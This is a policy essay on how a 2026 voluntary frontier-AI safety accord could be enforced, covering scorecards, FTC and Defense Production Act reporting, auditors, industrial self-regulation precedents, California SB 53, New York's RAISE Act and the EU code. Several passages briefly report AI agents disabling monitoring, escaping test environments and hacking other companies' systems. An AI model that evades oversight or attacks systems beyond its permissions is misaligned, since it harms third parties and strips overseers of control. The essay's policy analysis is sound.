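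The companies offer a commercial reason to believe they will keep their commitments. The accord makes each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely and in a way that builds trust". Jensen Huang of Nvidia said at the White House, "Safety is how trust is earned." Mark Zuckerberg also stressed the need for public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If customers prefer developers they trust, a company caught skimping on safety will lose money even if the FTC does not act. Dario Amodei of Anthropic sounded less settled, telling reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

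Supporters also argue that voluntary commitments can keep up with the technology better than laws can, and the 2023 commitments are a fairly good example. The July version covered only models beyond the industry frontier, so it meant little for a company far behind. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the wording so that each company's promises covered any model more powerful than its own best one. The change took two months, and Congress rarely amends a statute that fast. The September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), also ties risk management to "the capabilities of each AI system".

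BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* is skeptical of voluntary review, but even it grants that "new capabilities emerge faster than agencies can promulgate rules". The organization runs self-regulation programs for other industries, so it has a professional interest in what counts as genuine self-regulation.

Penalties can also make companies less candid. OpenAI reported that agents had disabled monitoring, and California's attorney general has already used that report against the company. A developer that expects its incident reports to be cited in a legal complaint has good reason to write fewer. American aviation authorities address this problem by waiving some penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes. The risk of losing such reports seems the best argument for not punishing companies for what they disclose in at least some AI safety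 reports, although it doesn't justify leniency toward a company that reports nothing.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports the accord with reservations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" toward a self-regulation standard, but warns that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

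### How exposure is supposed to work

Exposure can change a company's behavior only if three things happen. First, the company or someone who has inspected it has to disclose what the company does. Outsiders then have to compare that conduct with what other companies do or with the company's own promises. Finally, people whose decisions the company cares about have to act on the comparison.

Companies will disclose a good deal when they have a deadline and an audience. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a "flurry of announcements" as the Paris summit opened in February 2025, the Seoul signatories' deadline for safety frameworks. Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published frameworks, and Google DeepMind updated its existing one. None of them faced a fine for missing the deadline. But under the AI Seoul Summit (2024) text, companies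 need only be "appropriately transparent" with outsiders, and they may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Companies' frameworks are harder to compare because each company chose its own thresholds and terms. A hospital choosing between two chatbots is unlikely to read both frameworks and work out which is stricter. It needs someone else to ask every company the same questions, and scorecards are an attempt to do that.

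The evidence on the last step is mixed, and it differs by audience.

Business customers already press cloud companies to be audited. Many won't sign a contract until they have seen a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a supplier's controls over data. American law generally doesn't require such audits, as BSA (2024), a trade group for software companies, notes. But a SOC 2 report is about the customer's own data, and customers have less reason to ask about controls that stop a model from helping a stranger make a pathogen.

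OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in September 2026 that the company would delay its public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu. This suggests safety matters for a stock market listing. But OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, ten weeks after it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. If investors are willing to fund OpenAI despite its hacking another company, a late audit probably won't deter them.

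Employees can react to a disclosure within days. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Current and former staff were furious. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized, and within a week the company was telling former employees that it would not enforce the agreements, without any regulator being involved. Frontier developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, so pressure from staff may be the most effective kind, though it depends on staff caring about the particular promise.

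The accord mentions later legislation, and a company that fears legislators will pass a law has a reason to make the voluntary version work. That fear is weaker while Trump opposes such a law.

### A scorecard for the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how much outsiders can learn about whether companies keep their commitments. They scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, using information available by 31 December 2024.

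The text of the eight commitments doesn't say how much a company must do to keep one, so the researchers couldn't mark each as kept or broken. Instead, they split the commitments into 30 indicators, each quoted verbatim from the text. The promise to publish reports became seven indicators, and the promise to protect model weights became three: cybersecurity practices for the weights, limits on which staff can access them, and a program to detect insider threats.

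The researchers then gave each company a 1 or a 0 on every indicator, for 480 scores in all. A company got a 1 if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers searched company websites, model reports and policies, and used an AI search engine to find documents they had missed. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company could control its score by deciding what to publish.

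The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with four (13 percent). The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that joined in September.

The gap in scores between early and late signatories probably has more to do with the kinds of companies in each group than with when they signed. The six highest scorers were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all large developers that signed in the first round. Several later signatories, such as Salesforce and Palantir, mostly build products on other companies' models, so some commitments hardly apply to them. The top six also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Membership may have raised their scores directly, because one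 indicator measured whether a company took part in a forum for sharing information.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, or eight of a possible 48 points. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, which have since signed the 2026 accord.

### Why a low score can mean silence

A score of zero in this study doesn't show that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might have an excellent program for catching insiders who try to steal its model weights, but keep the details private so that insiders can't evade it. It might also have shared the details with the government in confidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but argue that companies could nearly always disclose a little more without harming their security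 or their business.

A high score doesn't prove good conduct either. The researchers accepted what companies said about themselves, so a company that described a red-team exercise it never ran would have scored a 1. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI might have tested its models in much the same way if it had never made the White House commitments.

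The study is therefore good evidence of how much companies disclose, but rather weak evidence of what they do. Disclosure still matters for enforcement, because outsiders can't expose a breach without information. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and that companies publish a report on what they have done, for example after six months. The 2026 accord does not require such a report.

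Scorecards also counteract the incentive that consumer-protection law gives companies to say little. A company that discloses less gives the FTC less to sue over, but it gets a zero on a scorecard for what it leaves out. A developer's lawyers may therefore advise saying less in a safety report while its public relations staff advise saying more. If the government wants more disclosure, it helps to have both scorecards, which push companies to disclose, and consumer-protection law, which deters them from making misleading claims.

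### Whether scores improve after publication

If public exposure changes how companies behave, their scores should rise once they have seen them. The best record of whether this happens comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities use to score developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their data, models and policies. Wang and colleagues adapted their method from this index.

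The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Part of the increase came from a change in procedure. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, which included information the companies had never published before. This is still a success for public reporting, because the companies disclosed that information at the request of academics.

The average then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had made the indicators more demanding and added companies that disclosed very little, such as xAI and Midjourney, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. But some companies' own scores also fell steeply, with Meta dropping from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18. IBM scored 95, which suggests that it was possible to meet the tougher indicators.

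Another scorecard, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives companies letter grades for their safety practices in general. In December 2024, Anthropic had the top grade, a C. A year later, OpenAI had improved from a D+ to a C+, but the top grade was still only a C+, which it shared with Anthropic.

These figures modestly support the case for public exposure. Companies respond when someone asks them specific questions and then ranks them publicly. They can also stop responding, and the scorecards show no sign that Meta or Mistral faced significant consequences for doing so.

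### Getting reports without a new law

Governments themselves have at least three ways to get reports from AI companies under existing powers. These differ mainly in whether a company may refuse and whether the public sees the reports.

The gentlest option is a questionnaire run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD began collecting reports on how companies follow it. The questions cover seven areas, including how a developer identifies risks, secures its systems and handles incidents. The OECD publishes the answers side by side on a website, which makes them much easier to compare. About 20 organizations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. But companies can decline to take part, and the OECD doesn't verify the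 answers it receives.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission order companies to file special reports about their business, even when it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. A company that ignores the order risks daily fines and a court order to comply. The agency has used this power on AI companies at least twice. In January 2024 it questioned Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships, and in September 2025 it asked seven companies how they protect children who use chatbots as companions.

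An FTC study of the accord would be fairly easy to start. Federal agencies normally need clearance from the White House budget office to ask ten or more companies the same questions, and getting it can take months. The accord has only six signatories, so the FTC could ask each of them without that clearance who its auditor is, what the auditor examined and what it found.

The results might come too late to matter, though. The FTC took a year to report on AI partnerships, and its study of social media and video companies ran from December 2020 to September 2024. The law also bars the agency from publishing trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The social media report mostly described practices without linking them to particular companies, so readers couldn't tell which company to blame and had little to compare.

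The strongest power to compel reporting comes from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the President collect information from industry to assess what national defense requires. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any model known at the time had used. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and explain how they protected their model weights. Willfully refusing to supply information under the statute is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison or a $10,000 fine.

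A government without an AI statute turned parts of the 2023 commitments into a legal duty to report. The duty covered model weights, about which Wang and colleagues found almost no public information. But the statute it used protects confidential business information, so the answers stayed with the government, where officials could use them but customers and researchers could not.

The reporting duty was also easy to remove. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but never finished it. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Accountable Tech (2025), a campaign group, criticised the revocation, saying the order had "laid the groundwork for basic accountability". A future president could issue a similar order as long as the statute is in force, and Congress renews it for a few years at a time.

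The Trump administration has preferred private cooperation. Under a voluntary framework that it reviewed with four developers in August 2026, a company can submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to a blog post by Goryachev. The companies get confidentiality in return. The tests may well make the models safer, but they give the public no new information to compare.

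### The accord's auditors

External audits could address the main weakness of scorecards, because an auditor can examine what a company does as well as what it publishes. But the 2026 accord lets companies set most of the terms of their audits, whereas outside rules set the terms for auditing a listed company's accounts.

| | Audit of a listed company's accounts | External audit under the 2026 accord |
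|---|---|---|
| Who may do it | An accounting firm registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects its work | Any "independent external auditor or evaluator" |
| Who chooses and pays | The company, through independent directors on its audit committee | The company; the accord doesn't say who decides |
| Standard | Accounting and auditing rules written by outside bodies | Whether controls "are operating as intended" |
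| Who sees the result | The public, in the annual report | The company's board committee |
| After a bad result | The company may have to correct its accounts, and regulators can act | The company's own team fixes the problem, and the committee oversees it |

People who sell audits have been among the sharpest critics of these terms. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise even if one commissioned a thorough audit and the other a superficial one. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favorable report. A customer could easily mistake that report for an endorsement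 of the whole system.

Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent review of the assessors' work. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a similar argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He says rules would protect the public and also protect auditors who work properly "from being undercut by those who don't".

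Both have an obvious commercial interest. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and stricter qualifications would keep out cheaper competitors. But BSA, whose members would have to pay for audits, made the same complaint when it opposed mandatory third-party audits of AI in 2024. Its senior vice president, Aaron Cooper, told Politico, "In order to audit something, you need to have a standard" (Ng, 2024, *BSA Calls for Congress To Follow Globally Interoperable Standards When Developing Legislation*). BSA preferred that companies assess their own systems. The standard is probably missing, since both the sellers of audits and the reluctant buyers say it is.

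Some standards are beginning to appear. Desai points to a joint offering by the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, and the company AIUC. It combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. This may suit a business that wants to deploy a customer-service agent, but it is less clear that it would show whether a developer can contain an experimental model, which was the problem at OpenAI in July.

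When a company pays for its own audit, even an honest auditor has a conflict of interest, because wanting to be hired again gives it a reason to go easy. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on auditing algorithms, compares this with audits of companies' environmental and social records, where similar conflicts have lowered quality. It also warns that arranging access for an auditor is difficult and that an unclear scope makes assessments unfocused and expensive. Financial auditors have the same conflict, but they answer to a regulator that can inspect their files and fine them, and nobody has that role for AI.

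Competent auditors may also be hard to find. The NTIA, a technology policy agency in the Commerce Department, noted in a report on AI accountability that many of the people who can test models work at the AI companies. It added that nondisclosure agreements can stop outside testers from sharing what they learn. An accounting firm knows how to check whether a company followed a procedure, but may not know whether the procedure would stop a capable agent from escaping. A specialist laboratory may have the opposite problem. Desai thinks an assessment needs both kinds of expertise.

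The biggest obstacle for supporters of exposure is that nobody outside the company has to see the report. An auditor could find that the controls failed, tell the board committee, and still fully comply with the accord. Much then depends on the committee's independence, which may be limited. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

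The task force could fix some of this without any new power by asking each of the six companies to publish its auditor's name, the scope of the auditor's work, any other business between the two, and a summary of the auditor's conclusions. Security details could stay private. Accountants do something similar for data security, where a client can commission a short public version of its SOC 2 report, called a SOC 3. If a company refused the request, the task force could say so publicly.

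### Proposals for an industry standards body

AI companies have been discussing a body that could supply the missing standards. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an organization to test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. He proposed a US-led body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes rules for American brokerage firms, examines the firms and disciplines violators.

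Other executives want different arrangements. Amodei has called for giving outside teams "employee-like access" to a developer so they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. That would give evaluators much better information than a visiting auditor gets. Elon Musk suggested that leading companies, including a few from China, test each other's models before release. Rivals would have the expertise, and they wouldn't go easy on a competitor to win repeat business. But they might exaggerate a fault to delay a competitor's launch, and a developer would hesitate to give them access to its best model.

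An industry body could decide who may audit a frontier developer and what the auditor must test. It could also publish results in a common format so that they can be compared. It would be less effective at making companies act on the results. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Those tools, according to Bogen, include standards for measurement, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks and a duty to fix what the testers find. Without them, Bogen warns, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise".

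FINRA has such tools because federal law supports it. A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA, so expulsion can put it out of business. A company expelled from a voluntary AI body could keep releasing models. Expulsion would hurt it only if customers, insurers or government buyers insisted on membership.

Giving the body legal force would raise constitutional questions. Frazier (2026) urges caution for that reason in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, another Cato article, and argues that new governance should address clear market failures or cases where uncertainty about the rules holds back important development. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably cannot expel a member before the Securities and Exchange Commission has reviewed the decision, because a private organization may not exercise that much government power unsupervised.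 An AI body would presumably need a federal agency above it with the expertise and authority to review its decisions.

A purely private body avoids that problem, but could face antitrust challenges. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI jointly decided that a smaller competitor's model wasn't safe enough to release, the competitor might call the decision a conspiracy to keep it out of the market. Publishing test results and letting each company make its own decision would be much safer legally, but the body would then rely on customers, investors and staff to punish a company that released a model despite poor results.

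## The case that only legislation can supply consequences

A company could break the 2026 accord in a way to which none of these tools would apply. If a signatory says nothing publicly about the accord and its federal contracts don't require an audit, it could fail to hire an external auditor and probably wouldn't be sued or lose a contract.

People who want legislation don't think this case would be unusual. The company writes the promise, decides how widely to publicize it and can withdraw from it at any time. It faces a penalty only if it also breaks a law, which a careful legal department can usually prevent.

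Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, dismissed the accord five days after the signing, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). A decade earlier, social media companies had also argued that existing rules didn't fit their technology and offered to police themselves. Khan wants Congress to legislate for AI as it did for railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power.

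Khan had called for enforcing existing laws only weeks before, and the two positions are compatible. But Khan expects little from the FTC's current inquiry, because the agency's chairman has said that the President decides what it does. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Trump promised on the day of the signing that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. The same problem would arise with a new statute if Congress left the FTC to enforce it. To avoid this, Congress would have to let states or private plaintiffs sue as well.

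Alex Pascal argues more from incentives. Frontier developers race each other, and the public bears much of the harm from their unsafe decisions. A company that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, even if both signed the accord sincerely. A law would remove some of that disadvantage, at least among the companies it can reach.

Companies also face uncertainty under the present arrangement. Duball notes that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and cited doubt about which laws might apply to harm from chatbots. A statute could set out a developer's obligations in advance, which a lawsuit over old marketing claims can't do.

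### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Other industries have tried self-regulation long enough for researchers to measure the results. The best-studied example is probably Responsible Care, which has a similar origin to the accord. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the chemical industry's reputation. In 1988 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on issues such as pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbors. They assessed their own progress, and for many years no outsider had to check it.

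King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They could do this because federal law had required factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals since 1987. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

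Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. Once the program was running, members improved more slowly than nonmembers. Because the whole industry was getting cleaner, a member could truthfully report progress every year while falling behind companies that had made no commitment. An AI company's own account of its progress under the accord could mislead in the same way.

King and Lenox blamed the lack of sanctions. The association could in principle expel a member that ignored the codes, but they knew of no case where it had. A company could therefore share in the program's good reputation without following the codes.

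Their results don't prove that joining made a company worse, since members already differed from other companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for those differences in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, and their result was even worse for the program. Between 1988 and 2001, members' plants released about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the program.

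But in a companion paper on industrial accidents, the same two researchers found that Responsible Care had reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by roughly 70 percent. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its workers, whereas its neighbors breathe most of the pollution. If AI companies behave similarly, they may be fairly good at keeping promises to protect model weights, which are very valuable to them, but worse at keeping promises about harm to strangers, such as the accord's controls for biological threats.

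The trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring outside certification in the mid-2000s. Researchers have studied that version of the program much less, so the better evidence on certification comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Companies adopt it voluntarily, but outside auditors certify that they meet it. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that among more than 3,000 American facilities, those with the certificate cut their emissions faster than those without it.

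Expulsion seems to help too. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade association programs. The forest industry's program, which had expelled members that didn't comply, attracted cleaner companies than average, while Responsible Care attracted dirtier ones.

Certification works less well when the company picks and pays the certifier. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law already required many factories to commission pollution audits. The researchers left some factories under the usual system, in which auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For the others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone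 else repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report pollution as within the limit when it was above it, and the factories they audited polluted less.

None of these programs closely resembles frontier AI, which has no agreed measure of danger comparable to tons of benzene. Still, they fit the critics' case reasonably well. In the chemical industry, promises without outside checks or sanctions did little for the public, except where companies were also protecting themselves. The evidence on ISO 14001 and the forest program doesn't support the stronger claim that only a statute works, because both were voluntary.

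### A voluntary program that met its target

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) seemed to do better with a program called 33/50. In 1991 it invited companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. The goal was a national cut of 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, measured from 1988. About 1,300 companies signed up, and they faced no penalty if they missed their targets. The country reached the 50 percent goal in 1994, a year early.

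It is unclear how much of this reduction the program caused. EPA counted from 1988, so its total included reductions that companies made before the program existed. It also included reductions at companies that never joined. Federal law was already forcing companies to phase out two of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer.

Economists have disagreed about whether the 33/50 Program reduced toxic releases once these factors are taken into account. *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) found that participation significantly reduced releases among chemical companies. *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?* (Gamper-Rabindran, 2006) excluded the two ozone-depleting chemicals and found no reduction in several major industries, including chemicals. *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna,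 2007) concluded that the decline probably continued an earlier trend. Bi and Khanna (2012) reassessed the program using data on individual facilities and again found that it had helped.

If the program did help, it was partly because it had a numerical target and a deadline, which made it obvious whether the country had met the goal. Companies also had something to gain from EPA, which could inspect their factories. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found that companies that joined later faced fewer inspections.

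A 1986 law required the reports that made it possible to measure progress. Without it, EPA would have had to rely on whatever participants chose to tell it. No federal law requires AI developers to report how often their agents escape from a test environment. California learned how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents only after the attorney general's office started investigating. So even the more successful program offers some support for a statute, though perhaps only one that requires companies to report.

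### California's duty to follow a published framework

Legislators can also turn a company's own promises into legal duties without writing detailed safety rules themselves. They can require the company to publish its own rules and obey them. California did this exactly one year before the accord. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before.

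SB 53's main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The company must write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

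In the framework, the company must explain, among other things, how it sets risk thresholds, protects unreleased model weights, uses outside assessors and manages the dangers of models it uses only internally. It can change the framework, but after a material change it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A company can therefore still weaken its promises, as the Seoul signatories can, but it can't legally do so in secret.

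SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks either. An analysis for the California Legislature describes an exception, added late, for statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. Under the state's older consumer law, by contrast, good faith is not a complete defense.

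*California Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* makes a large developer liable for up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its framework, makes a banned statement, or fails to publish a required document or report a critical safety incident. Only the attorney general can sue.

This makes a case against a company that breaks its framework much simpler than a case under Section 5 of the FTC Act. If a company committed in its framework to have an outside laboratory test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, then released a model without that test, California would have to prove what the company had committed to and what it did. The state wouldn't need to show that customers had read the framework, relied on it or cared about it.

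SB 53 can help enforce the accord if a company writes specific commitments into its framework. A signatory that promises there to hire an external auditor risks a penalty if it doesn't hire one. If it describes its use of outside assessors in vaguer terms, the accord remains as unenforceable as before. The statute may therefore encourage companies to write cautious frameworks, much as consumer-protection law encourages them to say little in public.

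Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to the same analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They also removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure rules. Developers instead send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office, which keeps them confidential. The July attack on Hugging Face involved internal models, so the public would probably have learned little about the danger beforehand from SB 53 disclosures.

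From 1 January 2027, as ZwillGen explains, the state's emergency services office must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents. But it will combine and anonymize the incidents, so readers won't be able to tell which company had the most.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the accord's first deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments they passed in 2026 brought it close to California's law. Both laws cover companies of about the same size and require them to publish a safety framework and follow it.

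It differs from SB 53 in ways that affect enforcement. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and can issue rules. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The legislature's original version would have allowed penalties of $10 million and $30 million. It would also have barred a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what the company had promised. The amendments removed that ban, so New York's law now mostly enforces what companies write about themselves.

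### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act instead sets binding duties, and a voluntary code explains how to meet them. Since 2 August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

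These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice, which it published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter is much more detailed than the accord. Signatories send the Commission a safety framework and a report on each covered model, and they generally have to bring in independent evaluators before release unless an exception applies.

Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs and follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission then concentrates on whether the company is following the code. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way and can expect more requests for information. The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. It can't fine a company for breaking the code unless it finds that the company also infringed the Act, but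 a signatory that ignores the code loses its easiest way of showing that it complied.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went further than the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but a company that refused to sign the accord would have no duties under it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it misleading information in response to a formal request.

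| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (most capable models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework | Assess and reduce systemic risks; the code is one way to show compliance |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
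| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission |

The Commission may soon use its new powers for the first time. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. The Commission had asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models, after they disclosed that their agents had hacked other systems, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

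Some lawyers think the Commission has no authority over such testing, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission might argue that agents that escaped onto the open internet were operating in those conditions, but the companies could reply that they never meant to run a real-world test. If the companies are right, the EU can't fine them for an experiment that escapes before release, even though it can impose a large fine for a badly tested product.

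### Doubts about a new statute

Some people who distrust the AI companies also doubt that a new law is needed. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why anyone should panic "when you could just use existing laws". They suspect that the talk of slowing down may have more to do with Anthropic's and OpenAI's high spending than with safety.

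SB 53 makes this reply stronger than it was in 2023. A government with such a law can punish a company for breaking its own framework without passing another. California's law can in practice protect people elsewhere too, since a frontier developer is unlikely to keep different safety practices in California and Ohio. California doesn't require developers to have an external auditor, but its legislature could add that requirement without waiting for Congress.

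A statute can also be as vague as a voluntary promise. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) lets each developer choose its own risk thresholds, as the Seoul commitments do, and its own wording. A company accused of breaking its framework could therefore blame ambiguity, as OpenAI did when the Midas Project accused it. The law acknowledges that transparency is only part of the answer and that safety also depends on developers "taking due care", but it doesn't impose a general duty to take that care.

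Fixed thresholds can go out of date too. If a developer learns to build an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53's duties may not cover the model until the legislature changes the threshold.

A law also has to be enforced. New York City has required employers since July 2023 to publish an independent bias audit of certain software they use to screen job applicants. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the rest had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

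Bonta's suit against OpenAI raises a similar doubt about SB 53. The statute had been in force for more than ten months, but the complaint's caption cites only older laws. Those laws may fit the July attack better, so it would be premature to call SB 53 unused or useless.

These objections show that a law needs clear terms and a willing enforcer, but they don't answer the critics' main complaint, which is that the accord gives nobody the job of punishing a company that doesn't hire an auditor. A legislature can give someone that job. Pascal's claim that nothing else can work still goes too far. OpenAI's agreement with California is binding and needed no new law, although few other developers will need a state's consent as OpenAI did.

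### Bills in Congress and attempts to override state laws

In September 2026, Bullis counted dozens of AI bills in Congress, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Narrower bills have sometimes made progress. In January, the Senate passed one that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue (Steptoe, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, 2026). Broad rules for frontier developers have not become law.

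The main dispute is over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies would prefer one national rule to many state ones. Supporters of state laws worry that Congress will cancel them and put little in their place.

Congress twice declined to preempt state AI laws in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. Later that year Republicans tried to add a similar block to the annual defense bill, then dropped it. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the measure "controversial". It also describes a $150 million lobbying fight over whether states should be able to regulate AI.

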